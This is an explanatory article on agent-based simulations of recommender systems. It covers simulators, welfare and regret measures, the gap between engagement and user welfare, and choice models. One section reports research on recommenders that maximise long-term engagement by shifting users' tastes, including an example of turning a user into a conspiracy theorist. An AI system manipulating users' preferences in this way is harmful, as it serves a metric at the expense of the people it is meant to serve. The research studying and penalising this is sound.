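# Simulating recommender ecosystems with agent-based models: what the simulations can and cannot show about long-run user welfare

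## What a simulated recommender ecosystem is and why people build one

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as videos, songs, news stories or products, from a large catalogue to show a particular person. The users, the content providers who make the items and the algorithm that matches them affect one another over time, and together they form what researchers call a recommender ecosystem. For example, if a video site shows chess videos to fewer people this year, some chess channels may close, and next year the site will have less to offer the viewers who came for chess. A simulated recommender ecosystem is a computer model of this process, in which simple rules stand in for the users and providers. Researchers build these models to compare ways of recommending over periods that are hard to observe on a real platform.

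A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to decide what to show each user. A myopic policy always shows the item with the highest predicted immediate value. Engagement means observable activity such as clicks, watch time and return visits. Utility is the number a model assigns to how good an outcome is for a user. User welfare is how well users fare by some stated measure, combined across users and over time.

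Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that most practical recommenders are myopic and treat each user separately. In their thought experiment, a recommender knows everyone's tastes perfectly and those tastes never change. With a fixed catalogue, it can maximise total utility by giving each person the best match, and no decision about one user affects any other. But if providers can change what they make, a provider that moves towards one group of users moves away from another. The best catalogue then depends on weighing gains to some people against losses to others, which a policy that considers one user at a time cannot do.

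### Agents, embeddings and a clock

Most of these simulations are agent-based models, in which each user or provider follows its own behavioural rule and patterns in the whole system arise from their interaction. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Jannach and colleagues, 2021) made the general case for using such models to study recommender systems. The modeller specifies the agents, their environment and the ways they interact, then runs the model to see what follows. If popular items become more popular, that results from many small choices rather than from a rule written into the program.

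Simulations usually represent each user and item as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The list places the user or item as a point in an abstract space, where closeness represents taste. A jazz listener is near jazz records and far from metal. Live platforms also use embeddings. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "two-tower" model, which embeds users and items in one shared space and scores each pair by a simple product of their two lists. The image embeddings it takes as input have 768 numbers each, while simulations often use far fewer.

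Simulated time moves in steps. In SMORES, a simulator from the University of Colorado, a "day" ends once every user has received a list of recommendations and picked something, and thirty days make a "cycle". Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025) ran it for sixty cycles, or 1,800 simulated days, in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*.

### One round of the simulation

*Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that has all the parts. Each provider has a fixed point in topic space and makes items scattered at random around it. Points near the centre of the space count as mainstream and points further out as niche. Each user has a satisfaction score and an interest point that is hidden from the recommender.

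A round begins when the providers put out their items. The recommender estimates the user's interests, ranks the available items and offers a short list, called a slate. The user then picks an item according to a choice model, usually the multinomial logit, in which the probability of choosing an item is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the user's affinity for it. If affinity is minus the distance between user and item, three items at distances 1, 2 and 3 have about a 67, 24 and 9 per cent chance of being chosen.

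Consuming the item changes the user. In this example only satisfaction moves: it is a running total of past rewards in which older ones count for less. Other models let taste drift too. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, the full paper on the same simulator, give a rule of this kind:

new interest = old interest + λ · q · (item − old interest) + noise

Here q is the item's quality, between −1 and 1, and λ sets how impressionable the user is. With λ at 0.1, an item of quality 0.5 moves the user's interests 5 per cent of the way towards the item, and an item of quality −0.5 moves them away by the same amount.

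Next, each provider responds to a tally of recent engagement with its items. A lower tally makes it likely to offer fewer items in the next round. Finally, the recommender learns from what the user chose. In the 2020 example it revises its estimate of that user's interests, while in other simulators it retrains the whole ranking algorithm on the accumulated clicks. The next round starts with the changed users, catalogue and recommender. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape the behaviour that trains later recommendations.

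The 2021 paper simulates a simplified version with 2,000 users, 80 providers, and 400 items per period over 300 periods. Users' interests are fixed and known to the recommender. The paper compares a myopic policy with one that adds a "boost" to the scores of providers with below-average engagement and lowers the scores of those above average, up to a cap. Averaged over 40 runs, cumulative utility per user was 130.77 under the myopic policy and 161.34 under the boosting policy with a cap of 1.2, about 23 per cent more. Under the myopic policy, providers who got an early lead made more items, which won them still more engagement, and users with unusual tastes gradually lost the supply of items that suited them. Raising the cap above 1.2 lowered utility, because users then received items too far from their interests.

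That gain depends on the assumption that engagement determines how much providers produce. If the simulated providers had kept producing regardless of their audience, the boost would have had little to fix and would mostly have given people worse matches.

### Why logs and live tests fall short

A platform can try to estimate the effect of a new policy from its records, which is easier than building a simulator, but those records show how people responded to the old policy's choices. In *RecSim*, a post announcing Google's first simulator of this kind, Mladenov and Hsu (2019) point out that even datasets with a time dimension do not readily predict the long-run performance of a policy very different from the one in use when they were collected, because the data omit many of the things that influenced users' choices.

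Netflix partly corrects for this by showing a small share of members artwork picked at random with known probabilities, as Kong and colleagues explain. Analysts then divide each observed reward by the probability of the choice that led to it, so a play following an image with a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts ten times. This removes the old policy's bias from the estimate. The method works well for the reward that follows a single impression, but it does not show how members or studios would behave after two years under a different policy.

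The standard alternative is an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most lasted two weeks or less. The workshop participants agreed that platforms care about quarterly or yearly outcomes but cannot feasibly run ordinary tests long enough to see them.

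How much this matters is less clear than advocates of simulation tend to suggest. The same experts thought that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run. A review of 200 tests at Netflix found that launch decisions made at two weeks would have matched those made at two months 95 per cent of the time. The reversals that do occur cluster in changes to content quality. Facebook switched off some quality terms in its ranking, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. The group was more active by most metrics after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but above the comparison group after three months. A short test is therefore probably a fair guide for most product changes but a poor one for some of the changes that most affect whether people are well served.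 All these outcomes also measure activity, so even when early and late results agree, they do not establish whether users are better off.

Both groups of users in the test also share the same providers, which creates a problem that a longer test would not fix. Suppose a new policy, tested on 5 per cent of users, shows them fewer videos from small channels. Those channels lose at most about a twentieth of their audience, so hardly any close, whereas a full launch might force many of them to close. If a channel does close during the test, it disappears for both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the loss.

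Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define this gap as algorithm adaptation bias, which is the effect measured with a share ρ of users on the new policy minus the effect after everybody has it and the system has settled. They describe a redesigned thumbnail format that had no significant effect in two rounds of testing but a positive one after launch, possibly because creators had by then adapted their images to it. They give no magnitudes, so the case illustrates the bias without measuring it. Training data also leak between the arms. In the example in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), users in the test group engage more with recent content, and their clicks also train the control group's algorithm.

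Platforms can separate the arms of an experiment completely by dividing up creators as well as viewers, but this leaves each arm with a smaller catalogue, which can reduce viewing. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such a design at Snap with the same policy in every arm, so that any difference had to come from the design itself. With viewers held at 10 per cent of traffic, cutting the catalogue from 70 to 10 per cent of creators lowered viewing time on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3 per cent. The effect on the whole feed was roughly ten times smaller, but these experiments usually set out to study new content.

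A simulation avoids these difficulties by giving each policy its own complete world, with its own providers and training data, and running it for as many periods as the researcher likes. It also exposes no real person to a policy that may turn out badly, and academics can use it without access to a platform.

### The simulators

Agent-based modelling is much older than recommender systems. One of the earliest examples in social science is Thomas Schelling's work on racial segregation, from about 1970. Researchers first applied the method to recommenders piecemeal. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, online information diffusion and opinion dynamics, and found that 12 used custom software written from scratch. The studies of filter bubbles each defined the term differently, which makes their results hard to reconcile.

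Shared simulation platforms appeared at the end of the 2010s. *RecSim* (Ie et al., 2019) provided a configurable environment for simulating repeated interaction between a recommender and a user. It was built mainly to test reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward. RecSim NG, released in 2021, added providers, large populations that influence one another, and tools for estimating a model's hidden quantities from data. T-RECS, released by Princeton the same year, was designed for studying social questions such as polarisation. It was also meant for researchers with less engineering experience, and a basic simulation takes three lines of code. Adomavicius and colleagues consider the reinforcement-learning platforms good for optimising policies but less suited to studying what emerges from a varied population.

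SMORES added competition in 2025 by letting users leave one recommender for another. In its first experiments, people with niche tastes did much better once a specialist recommender existed. The researchers had widened the gap in tastes beforehand by multiplying niche users' interest in Westerns by four and dividing everyone else's by four. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) followed up with three datasets, three ranking algorithms and four rules about who keeps a departing user's data. Niche users gained in 35 of the 36 combinations. Their gains reached 192 per cent with video-game data but never exceeded about 7 per cent with book data, where niche and ordinary readers were more alike.

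The newest simulators use large language models, prompted to act as particular people, to make some decisions. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) names RecAgent, from 2023, as the earliest such framework for recommender systems. In later ones, language models play creators as well as viewers. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between scale and fidelity, in which large simulations have relied on crude rules and richer language-model agents have mostly run in small ones. The paper's system uses fast numerical rules for each viewing decision and calls on a language model only for selected tasks, such as writing a user's background or planning a creator's campaign.

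### From a simulated gain to a real one

The builders of these tools have made fairly modest claims for them. Mladenov and Hsu wrote that high fidelity to all of user behaviour "is not an explicit goal of RecSim", and the RecSim NG paper presents simulation mainly as a way to explore and compare methods under controlled conditions. But much of the interest in the results comes from the hope of learning something about real platforms, which raises the question of when a simulated gain in welfare is reason to expect a real one.

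Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches chosen data, and validation means testing the model against data that played no part in setting it. A calibrated model can still fail validation. In one RecSim NG demonstration, the fitting procedure recovered a user model's parameters from its recorded choices, but those records came from a simulation, so the result shows that the procedure works and provides no information about people. Simulators also tend to lack good data on people. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma: an accurate simulator needs large amounts of real behavioural data, but researchers turn to simulators because they don't have enough of it.

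Some uses need less realism than others. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) acknowledges that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and proposes deliberately simple simulated users to test how an algorithm behaves in extreme cases. If a policy deprives niche providers of an audience in such a test, that weakness is worth looking for elsewhere. Forecasting needs more realism. For RecSim NG's 23 per cent gain to carry over to a live platform, real providers would have to cut their output roughly as steeply as the simulated ones when their audience shrinks, and real users would have to make choices more or less as the simulation's formula specifies. The sum of affinities would also have to track something that people value. The simulation assumes all three conditions, so evidence for them has to come from outside it.

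## Stating the claim and choosing a measure of user welfare

How realistic a simulation has to be depends on what its author wants to conclude from it. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two well-known models. The first is a working physical model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test whether a proposed dam would make the city's water supply more reliable. Hydraulic pumps reproduced the movement of the water, and the engineers calibrated them with measurements from the bay. The model indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would cause disastrous ecological damage downstream.

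In Schelling's model of segregation, simulated residents care only about how many of their neighbours are like them, and that preference is enough to produce separate neighbourhoods. The model does not resemble any real city. It shows that segregation can arise this way, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it did in Chicago.

The engineers' advice about the dam would have been worthless if they had got the bay's currents wrong. But adding mortgages and school districts to Schelling's model would only have made it harder to tell what was causing the pattern. Winecoff and colleagues think that many recommender simulations are experiments like Schelling's, and warn that misguided attempts at realism can defeat the purpose of an experiment, which is to trace a change in the outcome to one cause.

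The provider-boosting result from RecSim NG could be used to demonstrate that a myopic policy can backfire, or to forecast the gain on a particular video site. The exact size of the gain hardly matters for the demonstration, but it is what the forecast would be meant to estimate.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by strength. It covers simulations in which large language models play the people, but its scale also fits other recommender simulations.

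- An exploratory probe suggests a possibility worth studying. Its author should at least show that the result does not come from one lucky random seed, prompt or model.
- A mechanism claim gives the reason for an outcome, for example that polarisation comes from people's preference for similar company. It should survive changes to how the agents are specified, what they remember, how they interact and how the researcher measures the result.
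- A policy claim predicts what would happen if a platform or government acted. It needs the most evidence, because readers may take the simulated effect for a forecast.

Claims need even stronger support when the stakes are higher, as in public health or platform governance. Ye and colleagues ask for robustness audits as well as evidence that the simulation resembles the world. These audits test whether a conclusion still holds after reasonable changes to the design.

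A claim about welfare also depends on how welfare is defined, and a small change in the definition can change the result. Winecoff and colleagues found this when trying to replicate a 2018 simulation by Allison Chaney and colleagues. Chaney's team had asked whether recommenders make people's consumption more alike than an ideal system with perfect knowledge of their tastes would. They paired each user with another whose tastes were similar, according to the algorithm's current estimates, and measured the overlap between the items the two had consumed. The replicators at first chose the pairs using people's true tastes, a difference of one line of code out of hundreds. With pairs based on estimated tastes, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal system did, but two standard algorithms made them less alike once the pairs were based on true tastes. Both definitions are reasonable,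 so a reader who saw only the word "homogenisation" in a summary could not know which result to expect.

### What to count

Most simulations measure latent utility, which they calculate from a formula the modeller chooses. The simplest formula equates utility with the affinity between a user and an item. Boutilier and colleagues use it in their thought experiment, then list reasons why it is inadequate in practice. For example, people benefit from a service through long use rather than from one item at a time, and the formula omits creators' costs and rewards.

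Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, use a richer formula for a simulated city in which recommenders suggest places to go:

net utility = benefit of the activity − cost of the journey + random noise

The benefit depends on how well the place suits the person's tastes, and the cost combines money with travel time, priced at what the person's time is worth. A recommender that considers mainly the benefit may send someone through heavy traffic to a popular restaurant when a nearby café would have left them better off. The great advantage of latent utility is that in a simulation the researcher can compute how the evening would go with and without the recommendation, whereas on a real platform nobody can observe how it would have gone without it. Its weakness is that it misses whatever the formula leaves out. In this model a journey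 has no value of its own, so a scenic drive counts only as a cost.

Engagement is a measure of what people do. Platforms record it in huge quantities, so modellers can compare simulated engagement with real engagement. But it doesn't measure how people feel about what they did, so an hour that someone regrets looks the same in the logs as an hour well spent.

Simulators that use language models as users can also ask the simulated user for a satisfaction score. This score is the model's guess at what a person would say, so it misses any difference between that guess and the person's own answer. The scores can also be too high. Language models may be better at describing content than at judging what a particular person wants from it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a study of Twitter, used GPT-4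 to label the emotion and hostility in tweets, and the results broadly agreed with those from human readers. The study relied on the readers themselves to say whether they wanted to see such tweets.

Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. It captures reflection that clicks do not, but answers are scarce, and people may give the one that sounds respectable. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When these participants put together a news feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and judged the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The researchers screened out four volunteers who showed no gap between words and behaviour,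 so the study does not measure how common the gap is.

Kim and colleagues also point out that surveys usually ask about a few individual items, while nobody could rate everything they see. One alternative is to ask people about their broader values and rank by those. In an experiment from *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 participants saw pairs of feeds made from their own Twitter timelines, one ranked for engagement and one for a particular value, and tried to pick out the value-ranked feed. This tests the preliminary question of whether people can recognise a value in a ranking, but not whether the ranking benefits them.

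Later endorsement measures welfare by a person's judgement after the event, so it can account for consequences that nobody foresaw. But if the recommender has changed the person in the meantime, their approval may result from that change.

### Adding up over people and time

Whichever measure the modeller chooses, it gives one number per user per period, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, give the standard formulas. If U_k(u) is the utility of user *u* in period *k*, then

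welfare in period k: SW_k = Σ_u U_k(u)

long-run average welfare: lim (K → ∞) of (SW_1 + … + SW_K) / K

regret of user u: R(u) = U\*(u) − U(u)

maximum regret: the largest R(u) over all users

Here U(u) is the user's long-run average utility under the policy in question, and U\*(u) is what the same user would get under a policy designed for them alone.

Their smallest example has six users and three providers along a line, and each provider needs two users per period to stay in business. A myopic policy matches each user with the nearest provider. One provider then gets only one user and leaves, and total utility falls from 10.2 per period to about 8.2. (All figures here assume that a small distance in the example is 0.1.) A better policy sends two users who are almost midway between providers to the slightly further one. Each of these users loses 0.2, all the providers survive, and the total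 is 9.8. A third policy keeps the failing provider in business by sending it a user from much further away. That user loses 1.1, and the total is 9.1.

In that example the policy with the highest total also spreads the losses most gently, but it need not work out that way. Suppose three policies give four users the following long-run utilities, and a user who leaves the platform gets 0 from it:

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Sum | Average of those who stay | Lowest |
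|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 30 | 7.5 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 9 | left (0) | 29 | 9.7 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 |

Policy A ranks highest by the sum, B by the average over survivors, and C by the welfare of the worst-off user. B ranks above A on the survivors' average even though it drove away its least satisfied user. It is easy to average over survivors by mistake in a simulation that lets users leave, because the program may stop recording those who do.

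Maximum regret often agrees with the worst-off measure. If each of these users could have had 10 under a policy made for them, the maximum regrets are 8, 10 and 4, so C is again the best policy. But if nobody makes anything that User 4 likes, so that no policy could give them more than 2, User 4 has no regret under A and is still the worst off. A long-run average gives no weight to a temporary loss, however painful, if the system eventually settles somewhere better.

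The shape of the utility formula also affects how sharply these measures conflict. Mladenov and colleagues varied how quickly extra recommendations lose their value to a user within a period. When every recommendation counted equally, maximum regret was 60 per cent of average welfare. With the steepest decline they tried, it was 40 per cent, because a user who had already had one good match lost little by accepting a weaker one. The modeller can also subtract λ times the maximum regret from the objective. A larger λ gives more protection to the user who loses most, but the simulation cannot determine what λ should be. The researchers call their own approach utilitarian and say others could build in different principles.

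### How engagement can part from welfare

Platforms have a financial reason to pursue engagement even when it harms their users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that even a platform that aims only to make its users happy can serve them badly if it infers what they want from what they do. They compare it to a host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest who ate them was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

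In their model a user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. Four quantities describe the user's situation:

- *v*, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested
- *q*, the span, which is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more
- *p*, the "moreishness", which is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next item automatically
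- *W*, the value per item of doing something else instead

A session has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, system 2 is getting something out of the platform and gains v − W per item. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave but stays for as long as system 1 keeps taking the bait. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W per item. Therefore

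expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 keeps the user away altogether, and both numbers are zero.

With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and no moreishness, the average session is 5 items long and is worth 10 to the user. The platform then changes its content, and sessions double to 10 items. If the change raised the span q to 0.9, utility has doubled to 20. If it raised moreishness from 0 to about 0.83, utility has halved to 5. The platform cannot tell which happened from session lengths alone. If it keeps raising moreishness until sessions reach 15 items, utility falls to zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so the platform would see its most engaged users suddenly leave.

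In this model, engagement can sometimes be a good guide to utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the most engagement can differ from the content with the most utility only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible outcome. Surveys can help a platform work out whether span or moreishness is greater, because very long sessions should go with higher satisfaction if span is greater and lower satisfaction if moreishness is.

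The model treats only system 2's preferences as the user's real preferences. Someone who values idle pleasure for its own sake would give the same sessions higher welfare scores, and the equations cannot prove that person wrong.

The audit by Milli and colleagues indicates how large the gap is on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the site's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. Because the comparison tweets came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, the difference in ratings between the two sets reflects the ranking more than the choice of accounts.

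The engagement-based ranking showed tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (measured across tweets in the comparison feed), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. So engagement was a weak measure of what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

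Ranking by stated preference also had a drawback. When the researchers reordered each person's tweets by that person's answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents hardly changed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, half of them picked for engagement, so the exercise may understate what a platform could do with its whole catalogue. The audit also measured reactions at only one point in time, so it cannot show how people would feel after a year of either feed. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally.

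### When the recommender changes what people want

So far, each user has had one set of preferences, even if they did not always act on it. If recommendations change people's tastes, a modeller must also decide whether to judge welfare by the tastes a user had at the beginning, the tastes they have now, or the tastes they would have had without the recommendations.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, scored the same simulated policies in all three ways. Their users' tastes could drift, and the researchers set up the simulation so that people with certain tastes chose more predictably and were therefore easier to please. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement had a reason to push everyone towards those tastes. For the tastes people would otherwise have had, which the researchers call "natural",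 they used the tastes that users developed when a recommender showed them content at random. The table gives the total value of what users consumed:

| Policy | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy is the best of the three when judged by users' current tastes, but the worst by their initial or natural tastes. The penalised policy does well on those last two measures partly because the researchers trained it on them.

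Each standard is open to objection. Judging by initial tastes counts every change of mind as a loss, even when a user discovers a lasting love of jazz. Judging by natural tastes allows for change, but a random recommender still influences tastes, and the tastes people develop without guidance are not necessarily better. The researchers say that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes apply to harmless policies. They note that real users may change in more complicated ways and that not every real system will have an incentive to manipulate users.

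Two years later Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight possible standards and found a serious fault in each. One of their examples concerns Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories. The first one he sees lowers his welfare by 100 points and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he values each further one at 100. If each moment is scored by Bob's tastes at that moment, three theories give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him. Scoring by his later endorsement is even more permissive, since it ignores his original tastes and approves of the conversion after a single theory. Scoring by his initial tastes protects him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one even if he later began to have doubts.

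Serving people's initial tastes can also make them miserable. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though poetry will not make him happy. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even as he comes to hate the life. Judging by the tastes he would have had without the system does not avoid this problem, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

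The most cautious standard in the paper allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to no intervention. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it can also rule out almost every other policy, because one version's objection is enough to block a policy that all the others welcome. The standard also requires a definition of "no intervention", which is hard to give for a service that people already use every day.

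Carroll and colleagues also observe that which answer seems right depends on the situation the payoffs are said to describe. The same payoffs could describe a change that most people would welcome, such as a student learning to enjoy a subject that once bored them. A simulation contains only the payoffs and the rules for how they change, so it can show that a policy changed people's preferences but not whether the change was education or manipulation.

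### Running several measures side by side

A simulation can show the consequences of using any given measure of welfare, including surprising ones, but it cannot test whether the measure is right, because the program only computes the function its author wrote. If a modeller defines welfare as total watch time, a policy that keeps people up all night watching will raise simulated welfare, and running the simulation again will not reveal the mistake.

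A modeller can compute several measures of welfare on the same runs. The case for a policy is stronger if it does better on all of them than if it does better on only one. If the measures rank policies differently, the reader at least learns which value judgement the result depends on. This takes little extra computation, since the simulator already holds the complete history of every user.

The value of comparing welfare functions depends on how much they differ. Uğurel and Yabe test two rules for when a recommender should make a recommendation. The first allows a recommendation only if it will probably leave the person no worse off than staying at home. The second compares it with the best available alternative and allows it only if the expected shortfall is small. A restaurant with a net utility of 3 passes the first rule, but if a nearby café offers 5 and the permitted shortfall is 1,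 it fails the second. Although the rules can disagree, both use the same formula for benefit and travel cost, so if that formula is wrong about what people value, the error affects both.

Combining the measures into one score still requires a value judgement, because someone has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues (2022) add their three scores with equal weight, as a hedge against choosing the wrong one. The myopic policy then totals 9.69 and the unpenalised long-term policy 6.33. The two policies would tie if the score for current tastes had a little under three times the weight of each of the other two, and the long-term policy would win if it had any more.

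## Modelling how users choose and how their tastes change

A simulation computes every measure of welfare from what its users consume, so the results depend on the rule those users follow to choose items. Modellers either write this rule, called the choice model, by hand or fit it to records of real choices. Many add a second rule for how consumption changes users' tastes, since few people's tastes would stay fixed for the 1,800 days that some simulations cover.

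### Rules written by hand

The simplest choice rule, which needs no data about people, is that the user always accepts the recommender's top-ranked item. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* uses this rule, and another that picks at random from the list, to simulate users with no preferences of their own and see where the recommender alone leads them. This works as a stress test, but it reveals little about welfare because the users never turn anything down.

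Other rules allow for position effects, where people click more on items near the top of a list. In one common version, the chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(−α · rank). With α at 0.6, the first item is 1.8 times as likely to be picked as the second, and with α at 1.4 it is four times as likely. To set α, the modeller needs click rates for each position. Ordinary logs give only a rough estimate, because recommenders put the items users are predicted to like at the top.

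A maximising rule can combine position with taste by multiplying each item's utility by the attention its position gets. The user then picks the item with the highest product. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use a rule of this kind in which attention to rank *n* falls as n^−0.8, which roughly matches observed click rates. The rule has no random element, so a user shown the same list always picks the same item.

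### Logit and the option of choosing nothing

Multinomial logit, the formula in the RecSim NG example, makes better items likelier without making them certain. Real users often pick nothing, so modellers usually add a no-choice option. If item *i* has utility v_i and choosing nothing has utility 0, then

P(i) = e^(v_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(v_j))

where the sum runs over every item on the list and the 1 is the weight of choosing nothing, e⁰. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) puts a constant *c* in place of the 1. If the items' weights add up to 3, a user with c = 1 picks something 75 per cent of the time, and a user with c = 9 only 25 per cent of the time.

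*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) explains that logit's exponential can be replaced with another scoring function while keeping each item's chance proportional to its score. A weakness of all such rules is that the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on the list. If a list holds a jazz album and a metal album, each with utility 1, logit gives each a 42 per cent chance of being chosen and leaves a 16 per cent chance of no choice. Adding a second jazz album almost identical to the first gives all three albums a 30 per cent chance and lowers the chance of no choice to 11 per cent. A real listener would more likely divide their interest in jazz between the two jazz albums and choose metal as often as before. In the simulation, a policy that pads its lists with near-copies therefore appears to increase consumption.

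To fit a logit, the modeller needs each list as the user saw it, what the user picked, and the occasions when they picked nothing. Datasets of ratings or purchases usually record only the picks.

Users also find things without the recommender's help. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the user follows the recommender with a set probability and otherwise uses a logit model to choose from a separate set of candidates, which includes a random sample of items they have never tried. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) has the same structure and estimates how readily each person explores from their history. The less often simulated users follow the recommender, the less any change in its policy can help or harm them.

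### How the choice rule decides whether ranking matters

Suppose a list has three items with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and choosing nothing is also worth 0. If attention at position n is n^−0.8, the three positions get attention of 1, 0.57 and 0.42. For the logit user, an item's weight is its attention multiplied by e^utility, and choosing nothing has a weight of 1.

| Order, from the top | Utility under the maximising rule | Chance of picking the best item under logit | Expected utility under logit |
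|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 71% | 1.58 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 46% | 1.16 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 42% | 1.20 |

When the order is reversed, the maximising user compares 0, 0.57 and 0.83 and still takes the item worth 2. A researcher who compared the best order with its reverse would conclude that bad ranking does not reduce users' utility. Under logit, the same reversal reduces expected utility by 26 per cent. The items, tastes and attention are identical in both cases, so the choice rule alone accounts for the difference.

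The order 1, 0, 2 halves the maximising user's utility, although it looks milder than a full reversal, because the user chooses an item worth 1 in first place over an item worth 2 in third (1 against 0.83). The logit user does slightly better with this order than with the reversal. Both which ranking is worst and how much ranking matters therefore depend on the choice rule.

Logit results also depend on how sharply choices respond to utility. If the modeller doubles the utilities inside the exponential, so that users tell good from bad more reliably, the loss from the reversal is only 9 per cent. Halving them raises the loss to 37 per cent. A modeller who makes up the utilities instead of fitting them to data is also choosing this sensitivity, perhaps without noticing.

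### Learning the rule from records

In 2022, Hazrati and Ricci tested two choice models in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, using data from an online shop for sports and health products. The data covered 935 frequent buyers, 5,600 items and 250,000 occasions on which the shop displayed twelve recommendations. On about 95 per cent of those occasions, customers clicked on nothing. The researchers fitted a logit model and CatBoost, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, to the earlier records, using features such as price, brand, popularity and position in the list. Each model then simulated the next five months and was retrained every month on its own simulated choices.

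CatBoost predicted individual choices better than logit, getting 16 per cent right against 11 per cent. But logit came much closer to the overall pattern of clicks. The Gini index runs from 0, when every item gets the same number of clicks, to 1, when a single item gets them all. Logit's average error on this index was 0.007, and CatBoost's was 0.082. CatBoost put too many clicks on a few products and on the top of the list.

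A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 100 customers each have a 60 per cent chance of clicking on brand A and a 40 per cent chance of clicking on brand B. A model that always predicts the likelier brand gets 60 customers right on average, but it gives brand A every click. A model that draws at random from those probabilities reproduces each brand's share on average, but it gets only 52 customers right. Hazrati and Ricci's logit drew at random, while their CatBoost model chose the option with the highest predicted probability. Their comparison therefore reflects both the quality of each model and how it turned probabilities into choices. Drawing at random from CatBoost's probabilities might have removed much of the excess concentration.

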